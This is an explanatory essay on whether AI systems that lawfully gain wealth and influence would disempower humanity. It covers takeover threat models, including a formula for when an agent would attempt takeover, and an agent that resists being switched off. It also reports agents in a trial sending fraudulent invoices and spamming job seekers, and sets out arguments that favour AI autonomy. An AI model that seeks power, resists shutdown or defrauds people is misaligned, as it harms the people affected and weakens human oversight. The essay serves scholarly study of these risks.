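# Whether lawful AI influence counts as human disempowerment or acceptable coexistence

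## The dispute and what "lawful" means for an AI

Lawful AI influence is the wealth, bargaining power or political weight that an AI system gains without breaking any law that a human in its place would have to obey. Most writing on dangerous AI is about systems that seize power by force or deceit. A smaller literature, by philosophers, lawyers and AI safety researchers, is about systems that become richer and more influential than the people around them without using either. Some of these writers call that outcome coexistence and expect both humans and AIs to gain from it. Others think humanity could lose control of its future even if no one breaks the law.

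An invented case illustrates the dispute. A woman puts an AI system in charge of a small bookkeeping firm worth $1 million. The system finds clients, does their accounts well, pays the firm's taxes and tells anyone who asks that it is a machine. It reinvests most of the profit and spends the rest on computing time for ever finer simulations of the weather on distant planets, a project that no owner or client asked for. When the founder dies, her shares pass to a foundation, whose human trustees sign what the system puts before them. Suppose that the firm's capital grows by 40% a year, and that the country's total capital, $1 trillion at the start, grows by 3%. After *t* years the firm's share of that total is one millionth times (1.40/1.03)^*t*, which is about 1% after thirty years and about 21% after forty. The 40% growth rate is a generous assumption, and a firm that grew more slowly would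 take longer to reach these shares.

AI systems already run a few small businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses for Skyfall, a San Francisco startup, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the main decisions. One business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another earns 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to judge. An AI-managed café in Stockholm did worse. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the AI manager advertised for staff and secured permits for outdoor seating, then spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget to bring in $5,700 in sales.

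Optimists see little wrong with the bookkeeping firm, because its clients chose it for serving them well and much of its wealth would not exist without it. Matthew Barnett, a prominent defender of this view, uses the term peaceful disempowerment for a decline in humanity's share of wealth and decision-making that involves no violence, theft or impoverishment. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) compares it to the fate of the landed aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution, which lost its dominance as a class while many of its members grew richer. Human children are allowed to grow up, take on the freedoms of adults and use them to become powerful, and Barnett sees no reason to refuse the same to a sufficiently sophisticated AI merely because it is not biological.

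Pessimists ask who could still refuse the firm anything at the end of the same forty years. Owen Cotton-Barratt described one bad ending in a July 2024 reply to Barnett, in the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). AI systems that have peacefully become dominant might conclude that humans use too many resources, reduce human rights by legitimate means, and then cull the population to a remnant in something like a nature reserve. The law may be a poor defence against this, because whoever holds most of the power also helps make and enforce the law. Ian Turner raised this with Barnett in a January 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He asked what "peacefully and lawfully" could even mean once humans have lost their relative power, since they would presumably have lost it in the courts and in the use of force as well.

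### Agents, goals and takeover

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines agents loosely, as systems that plan for themselves and act directly in virtual or real environments. The café manager fits this definition. *Law-Following AI*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), defines them more strictly, as systems that match a human expert at every task a person could do on a computer. The dispute mostly concerns agents that come close to the stricter definition, since weaker ones would hardly outcompete a country's businesses.

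An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users wanted. It need not be hostile or criminal. The bookkeeping agent's weather simulations make it misaligned, but they harm nobody. Barnett describes how such agents could arise. Developers may aim for one goal but produce an agent with a slightly different one. Or the goal may fit at first but stop fitting when the people change. For example, an agent that a billionaire built to serve him may keep acting on what it takes to be his wishes after he dies, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

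Agents with very different goals have a reason to want the same resources. Money and computing power are useful whether the goal concerns planetary weather, curing diseases or making paperclips. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. According to Carlsmith, it applies only if the agent cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, and over a period long enough for the resources to help. For example, an agent whose only task is to fetch coffee within five minutes has no use for a ten-year plan to gain power.

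Takeover is the seizure of power by AI systems through force, fraud or other unlawful means. (Barnett and Cotton-Barratt also speak of "nonviolent takeover", which is closer to what happens in the bookkeeping case.) A wish for resources does not by itself make takeover attractive, because an agent has to compare it with the best harmless thing it could do instead. Carlsmith's comparison fits in one line. Let *S* be the value the agent places on a successful takeover, after subtracting any aversion to the means, *F* the value of a failed attempt, *B* the value of the best harmless option and *p* the chance of success. An agent that maximises expected value attempts takeover only if

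*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*, or equally *p* > (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *S* = 100 and *F* = −50. An agent that values a lawful life at 20 would be tempted by a 47% chance of success, while one that values it at 90 would need a chance above 93%.

Barnett's optimism rests largely on *B* being high. An agent that can sell its labour and keep the proceeds can buy a huge number of paperclips, while war is wasteful and may fail. The argument weakens as agents get stronger. When *p* is close to 1, the penalty for failure barely matters, so even a small advantage of *S* over *B* is enough to favour takeover. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI catastrophe rely heavily on the assumption that some AIs will find takeover very easy by many different routes.

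### Three senses of "lawful"

A legal person is an entity, human or not, that the law allows to hold rights and bear duties in its own name. Companies are legal persons, but as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out, AI systems currently are not. So saying that the bookkeeping agent "never broke the law" is ambiguous.

"Lawful" may mean that the humans behind the agent have obeyed the law, as the trustees did by filing honest accounts and paying what the firm owed. Existing law works this way. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that legal systems direct their commands at human beings and regulate even companies through the people who act for them.

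"Lawful" may also mean that the agent behaves as the law would require of a person in its place. Such an agent makes no fraudulent claims when it markets a product and respects copyright when it builds a website, whether or not those laws apply to it. Kolt and colleagues find some support for this standard in California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

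On a much stronger reading, the agent has legal standing of its own. It would own the firm's capital, sign the contracts and answer for breaches itself. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose something close to this, giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm.

An AI agent can do things that would be illegal for a human even when its owners obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden for damages under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI agent held the warden's job and did the same, the prisoner would have no one to sue. The statute covers only "persons", which the agent is not. The state has immunity, and the medical staff acted on a forged note.

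Optimists who defend lawful AI influence need "lawful" to describe the agent's conduct. An outsider cannot tell from the trustees' innocence how the agent won its clients. Legislators and courts decide whether to grant an agent legal standing, and an agent that has it could still cheat.

### Why lawful conduct needs an argument

An entity without legal duties cannot break the law. No AI system today has legal duties, so "this AI has never broken a law" is literally true of all of them, including one that empties strangers' bank accounts. The statement matters morally only if an AI should be judged by the duties humans have, which has to be shown.

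O'Keefe and colleagues offer the fullest argument in *Law-Following AI*. They want the law to impose on AI agents themselves duties roughly as broad as those humans bear, and to leave open whether agents should have rights. They call anything that bears duties, with or without rights, a legal actor. They argue that duties without rights are coherent because the law already separates the two in the other direction, giving young children many rights and few duties. An agent qualifies because it can read a law, reason about it and change its behaviour accordingly. We don't blame an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. Without such duties, agents would take over human workers' responsibilities but none of their obligations. In a critical review, *The Law-Following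 AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) treats this separation of duties from personhood as the proposal's central innovation and looks to Spanish law for an analogue.

An obvious objection is that many offences require a state of mind. Fraud requires intent, for example, and it is controversial whether an AI system intends anything. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts never observe intent in humans either, but infer it from conduct and circumstances. With an AI agent, courts could also use its instructions, training and written reasoning. If that doesn't work, lawmakers could define parallel offences without the mental element, so that a false statement made to obtain someone's property counts as a breach regardless of the system's internal states. The second answer seems stronger, because it relies only on facts a victim of fraud would care about and needs no theory of machine minds.

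Duties do not guarantee obedience, though. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and obey the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too severe, like a drug smuggler who never speeds. An earlier series of posts by O'Keefe, also called *Law-Following AI*, warned against relying on vicarious liability, the rule that makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongs. That rule gives a henchman a reason to avoid wrongs that someone is likely to trace. We would expect the bookkeeping firm's forty years of clean accounts equally from an agent with a settled disposition to obey the law and from one that has not yet had enough to gain by breaking it.

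A perfectly law-following agent would not end the dispute either. O'Keefe and colleagues set aside economic inequality and dislocation to concentrate on life, liberty and the rule of law. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum standard of good behaviour, and the bookkeeping firm meets that standard every year. Human law was also written for subjects who age, die and cannot copy themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that such law may suit superhuman agents poorly, and that they may come to make and enforce law as well as obey it. An agent that openly campaigns for a rule that suits it, wins, and then follows the rule exactly has acted lawfully throughout.

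### Questions of fact and the question of value

Part of the disagreement is about whether AI agents would in fact obey the law. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible. Within 72 hours, one had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and another had harvested about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Together the agents earned nothing. The trial is good evidence against assuming that competent agents will act lawfully. It is much weaker evidence about agents that are far more capable and have decades to plan, because it lasted only three days and tested a single blunt instruction.

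In the exchange under Carlsmith's essay, Erich Grunewald gave another reason for doubt, this one from history. He pointed out that fighting brought losses and risks for early humans too, and that no single human controlled the rest, yet the Neanderthals still died out. Barnett accepted that the less intelligent of two populations sometimes disappears, and denied only that this is the default whenever their values differ.

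Whether humans would lose influence even if every agent stayed lawful is a separate factual question. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, argue that this could happen. Bales, a philosopher, warns in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that philosophers are often poorly placed to settle such empirical questions.

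But suppose that, as in the bookkeeping case, the agents obey the law and humans still lose most of their influence. Would that loss be wrong? The discussion from here on is mainly about this evaluative question, which better forecasts would not answer. Barnett separates it from the question of safety. One can consistently hold that misaligned AIs need tight control because they are dangerous, and still deny that non-human preferences are in themselves a reason to control them.

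Barnett imagines robots that match humans in everything they do and feel, and differ only in being made of silicon. If these robots lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, Barnett thinks, humans would have no more reason to complain than they have when other humans get rich. Anyone who fears a peaceful rise of real AI systems therefore needs to explain what the morally relevant difference is. Barnett concedes that consciousness might be one. AIs might build a vast civilisation in which nobody is conscious, and such a future could be close to worthless even if it came about peacefully.

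Cotton-Barratt accepts that the robots and various other AI systems should be free to prosper, but thinks the problem arises earlier, when humans make them. Because humans make these agents, they have some say in what the agents will be like. If an oracle announced that the babies in a large crèche would one day have extraordinary influence over the world, it would be right to take more than ordinary care over their upbringing, and doing so would not violate anyone's right to grow rich later.

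## What human disempowerment means

Bales distinguishes three ways people can lose power: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. A rich, law-abiding AI might cause one of them without the others.

Domination involves power over others. A person has power over someone to the extent that they can get that person to do things the person otherwise wouldn't do. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a paper on power and AI, treats this as a relation between two parties, either of which may be a group. Such power need not harm the party subject to it. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. Power over others is domination only when it is illegitimate, and a party can hold such power without using it.

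Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, and the question matters for a lawful AI. Suppose the bookkeeping firm hires a hundred people at good wages. It gets them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and they are better off for it. On one view, which Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, power over people is domination unless its holder exercises it for their benefit. On a looser view, it isn't domination if they do in fact benefit. The firm pays wages for its own reasons, so it dominates its staff on the stricter view but not on the looser one. Bales favours the stricter view, and adds that the harm of domination must then be weighed against the benefits. Awkwardly, the stricter view implies that most human employers dominate their staff too, since they also pay wages for their own reasons.

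Incapacitation is a loss of power to do things. Bales focuses on the power to build a good day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding something meaningful to do. People could lose this power without anyone giving them an order.

Disenfranchisement here means the loss of human influence over the course of civilisation as a whole, and has little to do with the vote. If a human dictator ruled the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be deciding, even though almost nobody else had a say. Humanity would be disenfranchised in a case Bales imagines, where humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Those humans may be free and rich, but they have almost no influence over civilisation as a whole.

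Some researchers define disempowerment much more narrowly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, uses "situational disempowerment" to mean that a user ends up with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgements and actions that are not authentically their own. Someone who merely gets worse at arithmetic because a chatbot does it for them is not disempowered in this sense. The definition suits a study of single chats, but it does not cover changes in who owns the economy.

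### Why AI gains need not be human losses

A quick argument leads from AI power to human disempowerment. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it. AIs will gain power, so somebody else, probably humans, will lose it.

Bales thinks the conclusion doesn't follow because the argument uses "power" in two senses. Its opening premise is true of power as domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But instrumental convergence, the main reason to expect AIs to gain power, is a claim about the power to do things, which everyone can gain at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become very rich, and the patients gain years in which to do what they like.

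Bales avoids framing the point as a zero-sum game, because that would require a common unit for one side's gains and the other's losses, which may be hard to find. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who receives messages from an AI oracle, and measures the power of each differently. The person's power depends on what they can still secure for themselves, and the oracle's on how far it can move the world from the person's default course. On these measures, a gain for the oracle is not necessarily an equal loss for the person.

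AIs could still leave humans worse off by gaining power to do things, for example through how they acquire that power. They could steal resources, but even buying them lawfully can deprive others when supply is limited. An AI that buys up the last cheap farmland leaves less for everyone else, whereas one that invents a better mining method may leave everyone with more metal.

The other way is through how they use it. Someone who plants a forest or poisons a lake changes the conditions under which other people live, possibly for generations, without having to command anybody. AIs might similarly use their resources to make the world less hospitable to humans or to steer civilisation. They might also use their resources to gain illegitimate power over people, which would be a form of domination.

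Bales argues that how serious this gets depends on whether some AIs have broadly scoped goals, meaning goals that stretch over long periods and large scales. The bookkeeping agent's goal of simulating distant weather in ever finer detail is an example if no amount of computing would be enough. AIs with modest goals would each need only modest resources, but a great many of them could together use up all the resources in an area. Bales treats whether AIs will have broadly scoped goals as an open empirical question.

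If AIs became so capable that they had no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance, they would lack the main reasons Bales gives for an AI to seek control over people. Humans still might not be safe, because AIs would have a reason to acquire land and energy, which people also need.

### Relative, absolute and peaceful disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich in absolute terms, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs.

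The paper extends both ideas beyond the economy. Its example for culture is the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whom now produce more elaborate traditional art and share their knowledge more widely than before, yet remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole could likewise become livelier than ever but play only a small part in the world. In politics, relative disempowerment would mean that people still vote and politicians still nominally decide, while AIs draft, interpret and carry out the laws. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people live under rules they cannot understand, or under a state that treats them as a nuisance to be managed.

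Kulveit and colleagues count people as absolutely disempowered even if they are fed and housed, like cattle on an industrial farm, by systems they neither understand nor influence. These people have what they need, but they cannot ensure they will keep getting it, because they would have no recourse if the supply stopped.

In Bales's terms, absolute disempowerment in the economy is roughly incapacitation, and relative disempowerment is partial and growing disenfranchisement. The scheme has no separate category for domination, but political disempowerment can involve it, since a state that could prevent any protest would plausibly dominate its citizens, whether humans or AIs ran it.

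Barnett's peaceful disempowerment largely overlaps with relative disempowerment. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett concedes that humanity's influence may eventually become very small, so the term includes almost complete disenfranchisement. It excludes incapacitation, because Barnett would not call it peaceful if AIs took all of humanity's wealth or heated the atmosphere until humans died.

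Domination is harder to classify. Barnett's definition of a peaceful transition excludes cases where AIs subvert law and politics so thoroughly that humans lose all their rights, but it includes cases where AIs could do this at any time and never do. Barnett also stipulates that the AIs do not turn hostile later, so people living through a transition could not be sure it was peaceful, because that would depend partly on what the AIs did afterwards.

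### An example with numbers

Suppose that humans own $500 trillion and AIs own $1 trillion. Human wealth grows by 3% a year after inflation, and AI wealth by 25%. After *t* years the AIs' share of the total is

1.25^*t* / (1.25^*t* + 500 × 1.03^*t*).

| Year | Human wealth ($ trillion) | AI wealth ($ trillion) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 672 | 9 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 903 | 87 | 8.8% |
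| 30 | 1,214 | 808 | 40% |
| 40 | 1,631 | 7,523 | 82% |

The AIs pass the halfway mark shortly after year 32. Human wealth never falls, and by year 40 it has more than tripled.

The growth rates are invented, and AIs might not get rich this way. In the comments under Barnett's post, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that humans start with all the wealth. If anyone can copy an AI cheaply, competition between the copies should push their wages down to what it costs to run them, leaving them nothing to invest. Barnett replied that AIs might earn more than that until they saturated the labour market, and that restrictions on creating new ones could keep their wages up indefinitely. The example works only if Barnett is right or if AIs get their capital some other way, as the bookkeeping agent did when its founder died.

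Have the humans in this example been disempowered, and if so, when?

If relative disempowerment means a falling human share, it starts in the first year. There is no threshold at which it becomes serious, and the date AIs overtake humans depends on the measure. In year 30, AIs own 40% of all wealth but receive about 85% of the wealth added over the following year. By the second measure, they overtake humans in about year 21, when they own only 11% of all wealth. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other quantities, such as the AI share of GDP, the amount AIs spend without supervision and the fraction of major corporate decisions they make.

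The tripling of human wealth makes absolute disempowerment and incapacitation seem unlikely, but it doesn't rule them out. The total doesn't show how wealth is distributed, and tripling the wealth of someone who owns nothing does not help them. What people can buy with their wealth also depends on prices. Suppose the amount of land is fixed, and humans and AIs hold the same fraction of their wealth in land. Then the human share of the land falls from 99.8% to 18% by year 40, even as human wealth triples. Whether people can still live well on that share depends on which land they keep and how much food they can grow on it.

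Disenfranchisement is difficult to date because owning 82% of the wealth does not mean making 82% of the decisions. If humans keep all the votes, run the courts and can still tax the AIs, they may have far more influence in year 40 than their wealth suggests. They could also have much less influence than their wealth suggests in year 30. A shareholder with 40% of a company can often control it when thousands of small investors hold the rest, and AIs that acted together would be in a similar position among billions of humans who did not.

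Domination depends on what the AIs could do to people and whether anyone could hold them to account, which the table does not show. In a town where an AI owns the only large employer and most of the housing, domination might already be a problem in year 10, when AIs own barely 1% of the world's wealth.

In Barnett's view, all forty years count as peaceful disempowerment, as long as no violence, theft or impoverishment occurs during or after them.

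### Control, and losing it for good

Two papers from 2026 define the loss in terms of control and influence instead of wealth. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that are certain to be met anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count.

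On this account, one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. A family in year 40 may be able to get the house and good doctor it wants, while humanity as a whole may be unable to decide how much of the planet to leave wild. Chin and colleagues understand control at that scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humans can have this capacity without directly controlling AIs, and they can lose it without any AI gaining it. For example, AI-generated fake evidence could swamp the courts and make it harder for people to get justice without giving any AI more control.

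Because the definition covers only "plausibly attainable" goals, it can miss a loss of power. Suppose humanity would like to keep half the planet wild, but AIs have lawfully bought most of the land, so the goal is no longer plausibly attainable. If humanity gave up that goal and reliably achieved its remaining ones, it would still be in control on a literal reading of the definition, even though it could do less than before. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) offers a measure that seems to handle this better. It defines human power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever people happen to desire, so a lost option can count as a loss of power even if people have stopped wanting it.

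*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. This could happen while people remain numerous and prosperous. Handing decisions to AIs is not enough, since people delegate all the time and usually keep ways to change their minds. Meaningful influence doesn't require people to supervise everything AIs do, but they must be able, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

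Sienicki and Sienicki represent the current level of human influence by a number *H* between 0 and 1. A separate number, *Q*, is the probability that humans preserve or regain meaningful influence, given that a hazardous process is under way. Two societies might have the same low *H* but very different values of *Q* if only one has a parliament that could still tax AI wealth. Sienicki and Sienicki give no scale for measuring *H* and no threshold below which it is too low. They also accept that any assessment involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

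### What is left to moral argument

Under these definitions, AIs can become rich without humans losing anything they had. Humans can also become rich while losing their say in where civilisation is going.

But the definitions leave open whether a smaller say is bad. Barnett could agree with Kulveit and colleagues on every figure in the table and still disagree with them about whether the outcome in year 40 is bad. Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards the ends it chose. Barnett thinks humans and AIs would be sharing power and that both could do well.

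People have to decide which kinds of power are illegitimate before they can say whether anyone is dominated, so moral disagreements lead to disagreements about what counts as domination. Bales finds that moral judgement also affects how people describe the Milky Way case. Some would deny that humans with a flourishing planet of their own are disempowered, and Bales thinks the worse we judge their situation to be, the more reasonable it is to use the word. That judgement may depend on whether the AIs build something morally valuable with the rest of the galaxy, and on whether morality demands that we devote as many resources as possible to good ends, in which case one planet would be very little.

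Bales also thinks the answer may depend on when we ask. If humans and AIs already lived together, and the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for the AIs to have most of the influence. But that would not mean humans should have created such a society. In year 0 of the example, humans can still decide whether AIs should own anything, but by year 40 they would be deciding whether to take property away from AIs that may have a moral claim to it.

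## Whether humans would gain from trade with richer AIs

Many optimists about lawful AI influence start from the premise that people and AIs would trade voluntarily only if each side expected to be better off. Trade also tends to cost less than theft or war, so an AI that wants resources has a reason to buy them. On this argument, AIs could become rich by giving people things they want, without making humans poorer.

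The first step covers only people who take part in a trade. If an AI offers a farmer twice the usual rent for her field, she and the AI both gain, but the neighbour who used to rent it loses his living. He is not party to their trade and cannot refuse it.

Research on war supports the second step. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails, and not simply because their values differ. Suppose an AI and a human community both want land worth 100. The AI would win a fight with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, a fight would leave the AI with 60 and the humans with 20, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives the AI between 60 and 80. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and each side's loss from fighting falls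 to 1, the range becomes 98 to 100. Peace is still better than war for both sides, but it leaves humans with at most 2% of the land.

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that some of these bargains amount to extortion. An AI that would profit from a pandemic could offer not to start one if its wealth is doubled, then repeat the offer five minutes later at a higher price. A law-abiding AI would not make such a threat. But even in an honest negotiation, each side's share depends on how well it could do without a deal, and an AI that can manage without human labour has little reason to pay much for it.

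### Comparative advantage and a living wage

According to the theory of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, people could have something to sell even to an AI that is better than they are at everything.

Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 4 meals. The AI gives up one chip for every meal it cooks. The person gives up only a quarter of a chip, and so has a comparative advantage in cooking. Suppose they trade at half a chip per meal. The person cooks for an hour and sells the 4 meals for 2 chips, twice what an hour of chipmaking would have produced. The AI spends 1.2 minutes making those 2 chips, whereas cooking the meals would have taken it 2.4 minutes. Both gain, as they would at any price between a quarter of a chip and one chip per meal. The result would be the same if the AI could make a million chips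 or a million meals an hour.

However, the theory does not guarantee that the person can live on what they earn. They can earn at most 4 chips an hour, because if meals cost more than one chip each, the AI would do its own cooking. Suppose the person rents the land they live and cook on, and another AI would pay the landlord 5 chips for every hour the person works, to cover the plot with solar panels. The person still earns more by selling meals than by making chips, but cannot match that rent.

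The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to cover their own subsistence. According to a commenter under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to between 6 and 7 million, even though horses had long since lost most of their economic use.

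Horses are an imperfect comparison because they never traded with anyone. Sherrinford's post points out that the countries in Ricardo's model can refuse a trade and live on what they produce. Horses could not refuse because people owned them. Most humans can legally refuse, but that right is worth much less to people without land or savings, who cannot live on what they produce themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but the labour of the people living on the land was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land itself. Europeans took much of that land by force. Newcomers who obeyed the law would have to outbid the inhabitants for it, which would work only if the inhabitants were tenants or were willing to sell.

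*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets twice as many hamburgers for the same energy and the AI saves 10 joules. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used. An AI that valued the videos would therefore pay far more for the person's energy supply than for the person's work. AIs could then outbid people for energy, which would hurt those who have to buy it but greatly benefit anyone who owns a power station.

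A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes that if AIs can do everything people do with fewer physical resources, humans will have a comparative advantage "only in theory". The need for supervision makes human labor even less worth buying. A commenter on Sherrinford's post asks how little a toddler would have to charge to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients before it made sense to accept. The toddler might ruin the ingredients, so you might have to be paid to accept.

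The reply in the *AGI will not make labor worthless* discussion is that it is very uncertain whether AIs will be able to do everything. A machine may beat people at a narrowly defined job without replacing what customers pay for. Chess engines are far cheaper to run than grandmasters, for example, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* discusses Korinek and Suh's economic model, in which wages hold up as long as there are always harder tasks that machines cannot yet do. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, automation eventually reaches it and labour's share of income collapses. In another version, society reserves some jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything, although society would give up a growing fraction of its potential output.

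### The landed aristocracy

People who own power stations can live as rentiers, on income from property instead of work, as Europe's landed aristocrats did for centuries. Barnett compares humanity's prospects with those of the aristocrats in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. He points out that many landowners invested in industry and profited. Those who didn't invest often prospered anyway, because most industrial wealth was newly created and not taken from them.

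Barnett took the comparison from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had used it as a warning. Millidge argues that owning the capital might not keep humans in charge of an automated economy. In his account, the aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics just when factories, canals and railways needed enormous investments, but they still lost their dominance. Most of the growth went to new firms in new industries, which existing owners couldn't easily buy into. Even today, an investor who holds every company on the stock exchange misses the start-ups that will later displace them. Shareholders also know much less than managers about what a firm is doing, and this gap would widen if the managers were AIs.

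Millidge also makes an arithmetic argument. Suppose that in each economic generation a fraction *l* of the incumbents' share of the economy leaks to newcomers. After *n* generations the incumbents' share is (1 − *l*)^*n*. This share takes 69 generations to halve if the leak is 1%, but falls below 1% after seven if the leak is 50%. Faster growth makes each generation shorter. But the formula assumes that nothing flows back. If a fraction *m* of the newcomers' share returns to the incumbents each generation, for example through taxes, the incumbents' share settles at *m*/(*l* + *m*). With *l* at 2% and *m* at 1%, humans would keep a third of the economy indefinitely.

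Millidge does not expect this decline to make people poor, at least at first, and thinks they would probably live much better than they do now. Millidge and Barnett disagree mostly about whether a shrinking share matters. Millidge thinks humans who want to keep control of the long-term future must prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

The historical record is a problem for both of them. Historians such as David Cannadine date the British aristocracy's economic decline from the 1870s, when agricultural prices collapsed. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, tested this using probate records for 3,074 hereditary peers, which give the value of each peer's estate at death. The peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War and showed no link to the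 price of farmland. Instead, it rose and fell with the wealth of the British rich in general. The richest 1% owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s.

The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers left an average of over £20 million each in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Barnett is right that aristocrats as a group stayed rich, but for several decades they were much poorer than their grandparents in absolute terms. The comparison with a harmless loss of relative status leaves out this absolute loss.

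Millidge's explanation doesn't fit well either. If failing to invest in new industries had ruined the peers, their wealth should have fallen in the late nineteenth century, when industry was growing quickly. An earlier paper from the same research, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), finds no fall in those decades, absolute or relative, and dates the serious decline from the Second World War. It attributes the decline mostly to the postwar political and fiscal climate. The top rate of inheritance tax had risen from 8% in 1894 to 80% by 1950. Some of the fall may not be real, since probate records omit wealth held in trusts, and high taxes gave peers a reason to use them. The records also start in 1858, too late to show how much ground aristocrats had already lost to the first industrialists.

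The average wealth of peers hides some of the old landed families' decline between the wars, because it includes businessmen who received new peerages and were much richer than the landed peers. Rich AIs could raise humanity's average wealth in the same way only if we started to count them as human.

If taxes caused most of the aristocrats' losses, their example is more relevant to politics than to investment. Human owners of capital would have to worry about whether their property was secure as well as whether they had bought the right shares.

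### Who would own the gains

Lukas Finnveden argues that cheap copying would hold AI wages down to running costs. This also casts doubt on the comparison with the aristocracy, because the people who overtook the aristocrats did so by earning wages. In his exchange with Barnett, he adds that if developers can build AIs that reliably do what their owners want, most employers will use those rather than pay extra for AIs with goals of their own. A government could give AIs an income, but it would first have to control how many AIs people create, or someone could bankrupt it by making more.

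Barnett answers that nothing is inherently wrong with subsistence wages, and that freed slaves gained some independence through paid work even though they usually started with nothing. AIs would also enter an economy where capital is plentiful and labour scarce, which keeps wages well above subsistence. Barnett imagines that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have earned $20 a month if it had owned itself and been able to sell its labour. That would have covered its hosting costs and perhaps left some money for other goals.

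The dispute also matters for human workers, because they would compete with AIs in the same labour market. If AI labour became so abundant that AIs earned only their running costs, people doing the same jobs could earn no more than that, which would be less than they need to live. Owners of capital would do very well. If restrictions on copying kept AI wages high, AIs could save and grow rich, but human workers would also have more bargaining power.

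Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would concentrate wealth among owners to an extreme degree. Until now, production has needed both capital and labour. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Robots that can hold the hammers would remove this limit on the returns to capital.

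In a standard economic model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

(*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ),

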